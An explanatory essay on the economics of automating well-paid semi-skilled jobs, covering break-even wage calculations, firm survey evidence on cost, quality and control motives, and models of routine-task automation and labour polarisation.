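# The automation of well-paid semi-skilled work: why firms target it and what follows for the labour market

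## What is well-paid semi-skilled work, and what does it mean to automate it?

Semi-skilled work is work that people learn in weeks or months, mostly on the job, without a long apprenticeship or a degree. Examples include operating a factory press, searching property records in an office and driving an underground train. Automating a task means transferring it from workers to machines or software. Many economists and historians argue that firms automate to cut costs and make quality uniform, and that the jobs most worth automating are those that pay well although a newcomer could learn them fairly quickly. If they are right, automation should shrink those occupations and push workers towards both lower-paid and higher-paid jobs.

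Some of these terms are slippery. "Semi-skilled" covers a wide range of jobs, and "well paid" raises the question of compared with whom.

### Where semi-skilled work sits

Government agencies mostly measure skill by how long a job takes to learn. Under the US Social Security Administration's *Work Experience as a Vocational Factor* (2026), which guides decisions on disability claims, a job is unskilled if a person can learn it within a month, semi-skilled if it takes more than one month and up to six, and skilled if it takes longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measures of education and training* defines short-term training as a month or less, moderate-term as more than one month and up to twelve, and long-term as more than a year, with apprenticeship as a separate category. A job that takes nine months to learn is therefore skilled under the first classification but requires only moderate-term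 training under the second.

Britain's Office for National Statistics sorts jobs into four levels by how long a person needs to become fully competent, counting both education and training at work, but it does not define the levels in months. The second level includes machine operators, drivers, clerical staff, carers and shop workers. Cleaners and hotel porters are on the first level, technicians and the skilled trades on the third, and the professions on the fourth.

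The work itself differs too. In the Social Security Administration's *Skill requirements*, the typical unskilled worker places material in a machine or takes it off. A semi-skilled worker may watch the machine closely, inspect or test its output, guard equipment against damage, or move hands and feet quickly in a repetitive task. A skilled worker decides which operations the machine should perform, and may read blueprints and make precise measurements to do so.

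The Bureau of Labor Statistics' training classes for manual occupations follow much the same order. Construction labourers need short-term training, operators of lathes, presses and welding machines need moderate-term training, machinists need long-term training, and electricians need an apprenticeship. Millwrights, who work on factory machinery, also serve an apprenticeship, which the Bureau says may last up to four years.

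Postal workers only just fit a definition of semi-skilled work that covers weeks to months of training. New US postal workers need no formal credential and usually train for a few weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Postal Service Workers*, and the British classification puts postal workers on its lowest level.

Training time matters because it limits what a job should pay. If almost anyone can learn a job in three months, and it pays far more than other jobs that take as long to learn, people should move into it until the pay gap closes, unless something keeps the gap open.

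### What "well paid" means, and why some of these jobs pay more

In this argument, a well-paid semi-skilled job is one that pays more than other jobs with similar training, even if its pay is not high by the standards of the whole economy. The occupations in the table all belong to one class in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data for Occupations Not Covered in Detail*, in which workers typically enter with a high school diploma and no related experience, then train on the job for between one and twelve months.

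| Occupation | Median yearly pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Subway and streetcar operators | $86,380 |
| Gas compressor and pumping station operators | $77,320 |
| Title examiners, who search property records | $58,650 |
| Tyre builders | $57,390 |
| Dispatchers (other than police, fire and ambulance) | $50,340 |
| Packaging and filling machine operators | $43,220 |
| Ambulance drivers (other than medical technicians) | $35,450 |

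The subway operator earns about 2.4 times as much as the ambulance driver. Gaps of this kind have three possible explanations, and all three may apply to a single job.

One reason semi-skilled work can pay well is a worker rent, the part of a wage above what the same worker could earn in another available job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, trace rents to bargaining, regulations such as licensing, social norms and efficiency wages. A union may win a rate well above the local alternative. A licensing board may limit who can do the work. A company may pay efficiency wages, which are higher than it has to pay, so that its workers have something to lose if they slack or quit. In each case more people want the job than the employer will hire at that wage.

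Another explanation is a compensating differential, which is extra pay for a job's danger, discomfort, hours or remoteness. A driver who earns $20,000 more for night shifts at a desert mine may be no better off than a driver in town, because the extra money is what it takes to get someone to work there.

The last is scarce ability. A job may take only a few months to learn for people with very quick hands or unusually steady attention. If there are few such people, employers bid for them. A worker with that ability can usually get similar pay from another firm, so the high wage is not a rent.

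Pay figures alone cannot separate these explanations. Mail sorters and machine operators in the US Postal Service had median pay of $58,470 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Postal Service*, while mail clerks and mail machine operators at other employers earned $39,280. The work is similar and neither job takes long to learn, so part of the nearly 50% gap could be a rent. But postal applicants must pass a written exam, which selects for ability, and some of the extra pay may compensate for Saturday work, which many postal workers have to do.

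Which explanation is right matters little to the employer, who pays the same wage either way, but it matters a lot to society. Suppose, for example, that a worker costs a firm $60,000 a year and a machine can do the same work for $50,000. The break-even wage is the yearly cost of a worker above which a given machine is cheaper, in this case $50,000. The firm automates and saves $10,000 a year.

Now suppose that $20,000 of the wage was a rent. The worker's next job pays $40,000, which matches what the worker produces there. The firm has gained $10,000 and the worker has lost $20,000, so together they are $10,000 worse off. This loss arises because society has spent $50,000 on a machine to free labour that produces only $40,000 elsewhere.

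If the $20,000 was compensation for danger, the worker again moves to a job at $40,000 but no longer faces the danger, and so is no worse off. The firm's saving is then a real gain. The same is true if the $60,000 reflected a scarce ability, because the worker can move to another employer who will pay about $60,000 for it.

So of the three, only a rent can make it wasteful to automate a job that a firm finds profitable to automate. The waste occurs when the machine costs less than the wage but more than the worker could produce in another job. If the machine had cost $30,000, using it would have made sense for society as well, because the worker could produce $40,000 elsewhere. The waste also depends on the wage staying where it is. If the wage fell to $50,000 or below, the firm would have no cost reason to replace anyone. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who state the condition formally, assume for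 simplicity that rents stay fixed when machines arrive.

### Tasks, occupations and routine work

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over some of those tasks rather than the whole occupation at once. A task is a unit of work activity. The UK government's *UK Standard Skills Classification* describes it as a "job-related activity" that typically requires one or more skills. Postal sorters, for example, unload trucks, move mail around the processing centre, and run and adjust the sorting machinery. A scanner that reads addresses can take over some of the sorting while people still unload the trucks.

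Automating only part of a job can still reduce the number of workers needed. In its profile of postal workers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that mail carriers will spend less time sorting letters and will cover longer routes in the time saved. The Postal Service then needs fewer carriers, even though delivery itself has not been automated.

A technology may be able to do a task long before any firm finds it worth buying. Economists define an occupation's exposure to a technology as the share of its tasks that the technology could perform, whether or not any firm uses it. If software could do six of a clerk's ten tasks, the clerk's exposure is 60%, even if the office still works on paper.

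Whether a machine could do a task has long depended on whether the task was routine. A routine task follows rules explicit enough to be written down for a machine, such as adding a column of invoices or placing the same weld on every car door. Cleaning hotel rooms is repetitive but not routine in this sense, because every guest leaves a different mess and a cleaner would struggle to write down how to deal with all of them. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this kind of tacit knowledge: "we can know more than we can tell."

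Routine work is also different from semi-skilled work. Whether a job is semi-skilled depends on how long it takes to learn, while whether it is routine depends on whether anyone can spell out the steps. Driving takes weeks to learn but has proved hard to reduce to written rules, while some calculations that take people years of study are quite easy to reduce to such rules. Many machine-operating and clerical jobs are both semi-skilled and routine, which is one reason they come up so often in the history of automation.

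### Displacement, productivity and polarisation

Automating a task has two opposing effects on the demand for workers. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for a group of workers when machines take over some of their tasks. For example, a car maker that buys welding robots needs fewer welders for each car. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for the remaining work when automation lowers costs and output grows. The car maker sells more cars because they are cheaper, so it needs more people to fit the seats.

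Automation can reduce or increase a plant's employment, depending on how much its sales grow. Suppose a plant employs ten people to make a hundred doors a day, and robots cut the number needed to six. If sales don't change, four jobs are lost. If lower prices raise sales to 150 doors, the plant needs nine people, and at 200 doors it needs twelve. Output has to grow by two thirds to return employment to ten. Even then, the new jobs are in tasks the robots don't do, and a displaced welder may not get one.

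Automation also affects workers beyond those whose tasks are automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a ripple effect in *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*. For example, welders who lose their jobs look for work in warehouses, and the added competition holds down wages for warehouse workers whose own tasks have not been automated.

Acemoglu and Loebbing use the term interior automation for a pattern in which machines take over tasks of middling complexity while people keep the simplest and the most complex. In a mail centre, for example, machines sort the letters, while labourers still unload the trucks and managers still plan the operation. If most automation is of this kind, the make-up of the whole workforce may change. The alternative in their model is low-skill automation, in which machines take over every task below a certain level of complexity.

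Interior automation can lead to two kinds of polarisation. Employment polarisation is a falling share of middle-paid jobs and rising shares of low-paid and high-paid jobs, as when a town loses machine operators and gains cleaners and engineers. *Automation and the middle class* (Siu and Jaimovich, 2019) describes the middle of the wage distribution as having "hollowed out". Because this definition is about shares, employment can polarise even if the number of middle-paid jobs holds steady or grows. Wage polarisation is slower wage growth in the middle of the pay scale than at either end, as when operators' pay rises by 5% over a decade while the pay of cleaners and engineers rises by 15%.

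Employment can shift towards low-paid jobs without wages in those jobs rising. If many former operators apply for cleaning jobs, employment moves towards the bottom of the pay scale, but the extra applicants may hold down cleaners' wages too.

### The argument in four claims

With these terms in place, the argument comes down to four claims:

1. Firms automate to lower costs and make quality uniform.
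2. These aims lead them to automate well-paid semi-skilled jobs first.
3. The occupations they automate shrink.
4. The workforce polarises, as employment moves towards low-paid and high-paid jobs.

Each of these claims could be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence, although people often present them as a single story. For example, firms might buy machines mainly to gain control over how and when work gets done, and still end up replacing well-paid operators.

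Even firms that care only about cost might not start with well-paid jobs. High pay raises the saving per worker, but the total saving also depends on how many workers do the job, how routine it is and what the machine costs. The United States had 377,700 packaging and filling machine operators in 2025 and only 10,500 subway and streetcar operators. A company that develops machines to sell may find the larger, lower-paid group the better market.

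The claim about shrinking occupations is open to doubt for two reasons. The productivity effect may be strong enough to keep an occupation growing after some of its tasks are automated. An occupation may also shrink for reasons that have little to do with machines replacing its workers. Postal sorters, for example, have lost work partly because scanners now do some of the sorting, but also because customers pay their bills online and send fewer letters.

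Whether automating these jobs polarises employment depends largely on where they stood on the national pay scale. A job can be well paid for the training it requires without being middle-paid. Median pay for all US occupations was $49,500 in May 2024. A tyre builder earns not far above that, so automating tyre building would remove jobs from around the middle. A subway operator earns far more, so driverless trains would remove jobs from the upper part of the scale. Employment can also polarise without automation, for instance if an ageing population needs more care assistants and more doctors.

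## Do firms automate for lower cost, uniform quality or control?

The argument starts from the claim that firms automate to lower costs and make quality uniform. In surveys, firms mention quality more often than labour. Some historians and sociologists add that employers want control over how fast people work and who knows how to do the job.

### How a firm compares a machine with a worker

A machine costs a firm much more than its purchase price. Engineers have to design the workstation, fence it off, program the machine and integrate it with the equipment on either side. Fornino and Manera (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, break down the 2014 cost of a typical spot-welding robot in the American car industry. The whole system cost about $133,000: $33,000 for the robot and its software, $45,000 for safety barriers, sensors and other peripherals, $46,000 for engineering work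 such as programming and installation, and $9,000 for project management. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Automation and the Workforce*, cite an estimate that integrating an industrial robot can cost up to four times as much as the equipment.

The firm pays most of this at the start, so it has to convert the outlay into a yearly cost before comparing it with a wage. Suppose a machine costs $150,000 to buy and $450,000 to integrate, roughly the same ratio as for the welding robot. If the machine lasts twelve years, as *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020) assumes for robots in Canada, it depreciates by $50,000 a year. The firm also has money tied up in the machine, $600,000 at the start and nothing at the end, or about $300,000 on average. At 10% interest, that costs $30,000 a year. Repairs, electricity and reprogramming might add $20,000, which brings the yearly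 cost to $100,000.

The firm compares this with everything it would stop paying if the machine did the work. Wages are the largest item, and the others include benefits, payroll taxes and part of a supervisor's salary. A worker who earns $42,000 might cost another $10,000 in benefits and taxes and $5,000 in supervision, or $57,000 in all. The firm may also save on scrap (faulty work it throws away) and rework (the labour of correcting faulty work).

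If the machine does one worker's job on each of two shifts, it replaces two workers, and the break-even wage is $50,000. The worker who costs $57,000 is more expensive than the machine, even though the worker's pay is below $50,000. The general formula is:

break-even wage = (yearly cost of the machine − yearly savings on scrap and rework) ÷ number of workers replaced

| Situation | Calculation | Break-even wage |
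|---|---|---|
| Two shifts, no scrap savings | $100,000 ÷ 2 | $50,000 |
| Two shifts, $25,000 of scrap saved | $75,000 ÷ 2 | $37,500 |
| One shift, no scrap savings | $100,000 ÷ 1 | $100,000 |
| Two shifts, but the machine is useful for only six years | $150,000 ÷ 2 | $75,000 |

The number of shifts makes a big difference because a machine that stands idle at night still loses value and ties up money. On one shift it would also wear more slowly, so the true figure would be somewhat below $100,000. The last row could describe a firm that redesigns its product after six years and no longer needs the machine. Depreciation then doubles to $100,000 a year, although the machine and the workers are the same.

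The break-even wage also depends on the interest rate. At 5% instead of 10%, the machine would cost $85,000 a year, and the break-even wage on two shifts would fall to $42,500.

Quality can decide whether a firm automates. A worker who costs $45,000 is cheaper than the machine on labour costs alone, but more expensive once the firm includes the cost of scrap.

### Why uniform output is worth paying for

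Scrap is only part of what inconsistent work costs. Suppose a product has 50 parts and works only if all of them are right. If each part is right 99% of the time, about 61% of the products will work. If each is right 99.9% of the time, about 95% will. A small improvement in each part therefore greatly increases the share of products that work, and it matters more when a product has more parts.

Uniform parts are also interchangeable, so workers don't have to file parts down or search for a matching pair during assembly, and a customer can replace a broken part without sending the whole product back.

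Predictable timing can also raise output, even if average speed stays the same. Suppose two people work one after the other on a line, with no room to store half-finished pieces between them. Each takes 50 seconds on half of the pieces and 70 seconds on the other half, so each averages 60. But the line can move only when both have finished. Three times out of four, at least one of them takes 70 seconds, so the line averages 65 seconds per piece. Two machines that always took 60 seconds would raise output by about 8%. With ten people in a row, the line would almost always take 70 seconds per piece.

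Dixon reports that robots in car plants weld parts with the same precision for long periods, without the errors caused by fatigue. Dixon also finds that robots give more consistent results in foundries, where the quality of a moulded part can depend on the worker's skill. They also keep people away from intense heat and toxic fumes, and Dixon considers safety a primary reason for buying them in die casting.

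More consistent work may also need less supervision. Managers spend much of their time checking for mistakes and for tricks such as working slowly to keep a production quota low. In the Canadian data, the number of managers fell by nearly half between 2001 and 2006 at workplaces that adopted robots, compared with about 5% at other workplaces. Wider reorganisation at the firms that adopted robots may explain some of the larger drop, but it is consistent with robots reducing the need for checking.

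Uniform quality can raise a firm's sales as well as lower its costs. A supplier may have to guarantee that its parts stay within a narrow tolerance to win a contract, so it might reasonably buy a machine that costs more than the workers it replaces.

### Standardising the work first

Machines handle variation badly, so firms often standardise work before they automate it. A robot arm can pick up a part much more easily if the part always arrives in the same position. Software can process a form with fixed boxes more easily than a handwritten letter. To standardise a job, someone has to break it into steps and specify how each one is done.

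Standardising also makes workers easier to replace with other workers. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, model a job as a set of tasks, some of which depend on the worker's know-how and some on the firm's own standard method. Output per job is

A = z^s × ω^(1−s)

where z is the quality of the firm's method, ω is the worker's know-how, and s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardised. When s is zero, a worker with twice the know-how produces twice as much. When the firm has standardised half of the tasks, the same worker produces only 41% more than a colleague, and at nine tenths only 7% more. The firm then has little reason to be choosy about whom it hires. It can fill a vacancy quickly, which weakens the bargaining position of anyone who asks for higher pay.

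Fukui and colleagues give warehouses as an example. Workers once had to remember where the stock was, but many now follow directions from a handheld device or headset. In a study of retail logistics that they quote, the time needed to train a worker fell from two or three weeks to two or three days.

Standardisation differs from automation in this model because people still perform every task. The predicted fall in labour's share of income depends on firms being different, with the better ones standardising more. If all firms were alike, easier hiring would help workers find jobs just as it helps firms find workers.

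Standardisation could make a firm more or less likely to automate later. It makes machines cheaper to integrate because they have less variation to handle. But if it also lowers wages, workers become cheaper relative to machines. A warehouse that can train anyone in three days, and pays less as a result, may have less reason to buy robots than it had before it standardised the work.

### What firms report about their motives

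The US Census Bureau asked firms why they used certain technologies in its 2019 Annual Business Survey, which Acemoglu and colleagues analyse. The survey went to more than 300,000 firms, and 68.7% responded to the part on technology, which covered the use of five technologies between 2016 and 2018. Firms that used a technology could choose any number of reasons from a list: automating tasks performed by labour, upgrading outdated processes, improving quality or reliability, expanding the range of goods or services, meeting standards, or some other reason.

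Quality was the most common reason, given by 68% to 80% of users, depending on the technology. These shares are weighted by employment, so a firm with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. Between 50% and 64% wanted to upgrade old processes, and between 20% and 36% wanted to expand their range. The share that wanted to automate tasks varied much more from one technology to another.

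| Technology | Share of firms using it | Users who wanted to automate tasks (weighted by employment) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 2.0% | 66% |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.2% | 54% |
| Dedicated equipment | 19.6% | 37% |
| Specialised software | 40.2% | 32% |
| Cloud computing | 34.0% | 24% |

Without the weighting, only 40% of the firms with robots said they used them to automate tasks. Large firms were much more likely to do so than small ones.

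These answers do not show that quality matters more than cost, because firms could choose several reasons and most of those that wanted to automate tasks also wanted better quality. To account for this overlap, Acemoglu and colleagues counted the firms that wanted better quality or newer processes but neither automation nor new products. For robots, AI and dedicated equipment, this group was smaller than the group that wanted to automate, while for specialised software the two groups were about equal in size.

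The list also had no entry for lower labour costs or for control over the work. A firm that bought a robot to save on wages would probably have chosen "automate tasks performed by labor", but so might a firm that could not find enough welders at any wage it was willing to pay. Acemoglu (2025) and coauthors note that robot adoption has been especially strong in economies with too few workers and ageing workforces, so shortages do seem to be a motive. An older survey, of US manufacturing plants in 1991, did include labour costs. Plants named quality as the main benefit of new technology, followed by lower labour costs and then flexibility.

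Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021), in *The Robot Revolution*, give stronger evidence for quality, using data from Canada. Canada produces hardly any robots, so customs records of imports show which firms bought them. The researchers linked these records to tax data on 168,729 firms and to a survey of 3,981 workplaces. In 2001, 2003 and 2005, managers at these workplaces rated how important various aims were to their general business strategy. Dixon's earlier version of the study gives the results on a five-point scale. Workplaces that invested more in robots gave more weight to improving quality (a statistically significant coefficient of 0.108), but not significantly more to reducing labour costs (0.027). When the researchers compared robot buyers only with similar workplaces, the figures were 0.103 and about zero.

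Dixon's conclusion that a desire to cut labour costs did not motivate robot adoption in Canada goes further than the data allow. The researchers measured how each workplace's priorities changed as it bought robots, so a firm that had always rated labour costs as crucial and bought robots to cut them would have added nothing to the labour-cost coefficient. The managers were also rating their whole business strategy and were not asked why they had bought robots. Doubling a workplace's stock of robots went with a modest rise, less than a tenth of a point, in the priority it gave to quality.

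Some firms also invest in technology to make new products. In *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022) studied Finnish manufacturers that invested sharply more in technology because of a subsidy programme. They found that the firms mostly used the technology to produce new types of output rather than to replace workers in making the old ones. Employment rose, and they saw no change in the mix of skills. Subsidised firms may have different aims from firms that pay the full price, but the result is a reason not to assume that every new machine replaces a worker.

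Cost and quality motives can also overlap. The Unassuming Economist's *Labor cost, robots, and product quality* reproduces the abstract of a study by Junyi Xiang, Dongmin Kong and Fan Zhang, who compared firms on either side of geographic boundaries. Higher labour costs led firms to adopt more robots, and product quality then improved, so a manager at one of these firms could truthfully give either cost or quality as the reason for automating.

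How often firms mention a motive is a poor guide to how much money it is worth to them. Almost every buyer may expect slightly better quality, while a smaller number expect to save millions on wages. Managers may also find it easier to tell a surveyor that they want better products than that they want fewer workers. The surveys support the claim that firms care about both quality and labour costs, but they don't show whether either motive would have been enough on its own.

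### Control over the pace and knowledge of work

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American Marxist Harry Braverman argued that employers also use technology to gain control over work. Employers pay for workers' time, but how much work gets done in that time depends partly on the worker. Skilled workers have an advantage because they often know better than their manager how to do a job and how long it should take.

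Braverman thought managers try to take this advantage away by separating the planning of work from doing it. They study how skilled workers do the job, write the method down or build it into a machine, and hire less skilled people to follow instructions. The speed of the machine sets the pace. His model for this was Frederick Taylor, an engineer who timed workers' movements and wanted managers to prescribe each step. The economist Stephen Marglin argued in the same year that capitalists organised workplaces to control labour and keep more of what it produced.

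Suppose two machines cost the same and make equally good parts, but one needs an operator to set it up and adjust it, while the other follows a program that engineers write in an office. A firm that cares only about cost and quality has no reason to prefer either. In Braverman's account, employers also want control over the work, so they buy the machine that the engineers program. The historian David Noble argued that American manufacturers made much the same choice when they developed numerically controlled machine tools.

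Control and cost are hard to separate because control is usually worth money. If only a few people can run a machine, they can stop production and bargain for higher pay, which is why some nineteenth-century mill owners wanted spinning machines that would work without skilled spinners. A firm that pays extra now for a machine anyone can operate may do so only because it expects to pay lower wages later. Showing that control matters in its own right would require finding firms that chose it even though it cost them more over the whole life of the machine, and the surveys above can't identify such firms.

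In the Canadian study, as workplaces invested in robots, owners and corporate headquarters made more of the decisions about production technology and managers on site made fewer, as Braverman might have expected. But decisions about training moved from managers to ordinary employees, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that robots help managers monopolise knowledge of the work.

Krzywdzinski's *Toward a Socioeconomic Company-Level Theory of Automation at Work* argues that control is a motive for automation at some companies but not as a general rule. Managers and workers at some firms fight over every change, while at others they cooperate to raise productivity. In the 1980s, German carmakers introduced new automation with the agreement of their works councils, which represent employees inside a company. In the United States, managers wanted to depend less on skilled workers, and unions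 defended rules about which trade could do which job. The resulting stalemate was one reason American carmakers gave up their more ambitious plans for automation.

Of the cases Krzywdzinski describes, the South Korean carmaker Hyundai comes closest to Braverman's account. Its managers and unions have long been hostile to each other, and managers have repeatedly used technology to make the company less dependent on production workers' skills. Engineers do the monitoring and control work on the factory floor.

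The dispute has now reached humanoid robots. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hyundai plans to put about 25,000 Boston Dynamics Atlas robots on Hyundai and Kia production lines over the next few years. In June 2026 Hyundai workers voted by 92% to authorise a strike and demanded a veto over the robots, according to *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026). A veto would let the workers block a robot regardless of its cost.

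Krzywdzinski argues that how routine tasks are is not enough to predict automation, because companies with access to the same machines make different choices. These depend on the variety of their products, their business strategy and the balance of power between managers and workers. In the 2010s, the German car industry had about 50% more robots per hour worked than the American or Japanese industries. He attributes this to strategy. Volkswagen combined high volumes with many models, and BMW and Daimler sold expensive cars that needed very precise production, while Toyota preferred cheap, robust equipment that its workers could easily control.

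Much of this critique fits within the break-even calculation. A wide product range raises the cost of integration, and frequent redesigns shorten the useful life of a machine. A company that sells expensive cars gains more from precision. Differences in labour costs may also explain part of the gap between countries, and the comparison does not separate their effect from that of strategy. The balance of power is harder to include, since a union may be able to block a machine that would pay for itself.

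### Why firms hold back from machines that look cheaper

Only 2% of US firms used robots between 2016 and 2018, although those firms employed 15.7% of all workers. In manufacturing, the figures were 8.7% of firms and 45.1% of workers. Survey figures for 2023 in ITIF's *I Haven’t Worked in Industry, But I’m Right About America’s Robot Problem* (2025) suggest that robots have not spread quickly among manufacturers since then. In that survey, 8.3% of manufacturers had adopted robots, 55% said that robots were not applicable to their business, 14% said that robots were applicable but that their firm did not use them, and 21% did not know.

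Small scale is one obstacle to automation. Mileni Munari (2025), in *Beyond Skills*, treats automating a task as paying a fixed cost to make each unit more cheaply, so the firms that gain most are those that make the most units. If a machine costs $100,000 a year and saves $2 per unit, a firm has to make 50,000 units a year to break even. A workshop that makes 20,000 would save $40,000 and lose $60,000 overall, even if it paid the same wages as a larger firm.

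In the United States, robot use was more common among the largest firms. Of firms in the top 1% of their industry by employment, 5.1% used robots, compared with 1.7% of firms somewhat above the middle. This could be partly because robots help firms grow. But Acemoglu and colleagues report that adopters were often larger than other firms of the same age even before these technologies arrived, so in many cases size seems to come first.

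The gap is wider still between the smallest and largest employers. *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a blog post by The Body Problem about a US business survey, reports that 0.8% of firms with one to four people use robots, compared with 21.5% of firms with at least 25,000. Software has spread much more evenly, and nearly 30% of the smallest firms use it. That makes sense if installing a robot involves fences, sensors and weeks of engineering, while a small firm can often use a program with few changes.

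Small firms may also lack people who can run the machines. Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find*, a report on small and mid-sized American manufacturers, lists the shortage of skilled workers as one barrier to automation. Such firms employ 43% of US manufacturing workers, so their reluctance to automate means people still do a large share of factory work.

Uncertain demand is another reason to keep workers. Suppose a firm always has enough orders for four workers, and in half of all years it has enough for six. Each worker costs $60,000 a year, and a machine that replaces two of them costs $100,000 a year, even when idle. Two machines save the firm money, because each replaces $120,000 of labour every year. A third would be needed only in busy years, so it would save an average of $60,000 a year, which is less than it costs. It is cheaper for the firm to hire two more people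 when orders are high and let them go when orders fall.

Fornino and Manera model this idea by assuming that robots and workers can do exactly the same task and that robots are cheaper to run. If one robot does the work of k workers, each worker costs w and running the robot costs m, then kw is greater than m. With steady demand, or if firms could add and remove robots at no extra cost, robots would eventually do all of the work. When demand is uncertain and robots are costly to install and remove, firms keep some workers because they can hire and dismiss them quickly. These workers' jobs are insecure, since firms hire them for short periods to meet sudden orders.

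They then fit the model to robot adoption in US manufacturing between 2010 and 2014. A fall in the price of robots would eliminate relatively few jobs, while easier installation, or robots that do more work, could eliminate many more. The welding robot helps to explain this, since it made up only a quarter of the cost of the system. The model also implies that strict rules on hiring and firing may slow automation at first but can increase it in the long run, because they take away the flexibility that makes workers worth keeping.

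Toyota has been wary of automating more when demand fluctuates, partly for a similar reason, according to Krzywdzinski. The company tries to make parts only when it needs them, but an expensive machine pays for itself only if it keeps running, which tempts managers to produce more than they can sell.

Machines also handle exceptions badly. In car assembly, small deviations are common, and people correct them without much thought. A modern car also has several thousand different parts, some of them soft or flexible, and each needs a different grip. Assembly employment has grown even though each worker repeats a short list of steps, which seems ideal for robots, and a well-known estimate by the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automating the job at 98%. The German car industry had 113,100 assembly workers in 1999 and 169,800 in 2018. In the United States, the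 number fell from 319,800 in 2007 to 248,600 in 2012, then rose to 377,000 in 2018.

Several companies have spent heavily on automation that worked less well than they hoped. Volkswagen and General Motors tried to automate assembly in the 1980s, but people still had to do most of the steps. Apple and its contract manufacturer Foxconn had discouraging results when they tried to automate electronics assembly. Tesla tried to automate production of its Model 3 and ended up hiring thousands of workers to catch up with orders. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the "excessive automation" a mistake.

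A machine that handles most exceptions can still lose its cost advantage if someone has to stand by for the rest. In the earlier example, the $100,000 machine runs on two shifts. If an attendant who costs $60,000 a year looks after four such machines on each shift, each machine's share of the two attendants is $30,000 a year, and the break-even wage rises from $50,000 to $65,000. If each machine needed its own attendant on each shift, it would not replace anyone.

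Firms can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the product to reduce exceptions. Tesla replaced 70 components in the rear underbody of a car with a single aluminium casting. At Volkswagen's plant in Zwickau, the switch to electric cars, which have a simpler powertrain, helped raise the automated share of assembly from 12% to 30%.

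## Why would jobs in the middle of the pay scale be automated before those at the bottom?

Firms save more by replacing a highly paid worker than a low-paid one, but machines could not do most of the work in the best-paid jobs, so people kept it. It is harder to explain why people also kept low-paid work such as cleaning rooms and serving meals, much of which looks simple, while machines took over bookkeeping and parts of factory assembly. Economists give two explanations. Some simple-looking work is hard for machines, and some workers are paid so little that replacing them saves nothing.

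### Work that people can write down as rules

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gives the technical explanation. Computers take over routine tasks, such as checking the temperature of a steel finishing line or moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. In 2003, driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque did not count as routine because nobody could write down how to do them, even though most adults can do both.

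The economist David Autor called the difficulty of automating work that relies on tacit knowledge Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. This difficulty protects jobs at both ends of the pay scale. A manager settling a dispute relies on knowledge that is hard to spell out, and so does a waiter carrying plates through a crowded room. Clerks and machine operators, many of whom earn mid-range wages, do more work that can be reduced to rules. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) argues that computers replace people in such tasks and make problem-solving, adaptability and creativity more valuable.

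Autor, Levy and Murnane also give a formal model, in which output depends on two kinds of work:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour, and β is the weight of nonroutine work, between 0 and 1. Because R and C add together, a computer is a perfect substitute for a routine worker, and the wage for a unit of routine work must equal the price of computing. Nonroutine workers become more productive as the total of R and C grows.

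If β is 0.5 and computing becomes 10% cheaper, the wage for routine work falls by 10% and the wage for nonroutine work rises by about 11%. Some people move from routine to nonroutine jobs. The economy uses more routine work than before, but computers do all of the extra work as well as the work those people left behind.

This version has only two kinds of work, so it predicts a shift towards educated workers and explains little about cleaners or waiters. It predicts polarisation only when nonroutine work is split into abstract tasks, which highly skilled people do, and manual tasks, which less skilled people do. Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney made that split in 2006.

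Autor and colleagues tested the original model on 140 American industries. An industry whose share of routine tasks was ten percentage points higher than another's in 1960 ranked about 19 percentiles higher in computer use by 1997. The relationship was statistically strong, but it accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries.

They also scored the tasks in each occupation on a scale where the 1960 average was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average score for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points and the score for routine manual tasks by 4.3. The score for analytic tasks rose by 6.8 points and the score for interactive tasks, such as managing people, by 11.5. Both routine scores had been rising in the 1960s, before computers were common. The later shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

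The scores are rough, because they come from government examiners' ratings of occupations and use finger dexterity to measure routine manual work. A job can require dexterity whether or not anyone can write down its steps. The score for nonroutine manual work also fell in every decade, though more slowly after the 1960s. The data are therefore better evidence that routine work declined than that manual work survived.

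### Why firms leave some simple work to people

Fast food does not fit the technical explanation well. The kitchen is a controlled environment and the work consists of a few simple steps. Feng and Graetz (2015), in *Rise of the Machines*, pointed out that machines for the job already existed, yet restaurants kept using people. Manufacturers, meanwhile, were automating arguably more complex tasks.

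Feng and Graetz attribute the difference to training. Almost anyone can prepare fast food after little instruction, so the labour is cheap. Assembly work takes longer to learn, so the labour costs more and a firm has more reason to pay for a machine.

Their model separates how hard a task is to engineer from how long people need to learn it. The two can be very different, as the roboticist Hans Moravec observed. Children need years to master arithmetic, but the UNIVAC I computer of 1951 did it faster than any person while executing about 2,000 instructions a second. ASIMO, a robot from 2000 that could walk and recognise faces, needed about two million times as much computing power to do things that a three-year-old does without lessons. Feng and Graetz give these examples:

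| | Easy to engineer | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no training | Crushing rocks, preparing fast food | Driving a car, receiving customers | Child care, planning events |
| Training needed | Bookkeeping, weaving | Pre-trial legal research, trading stocks | Arguing a legal case, designing fashion |

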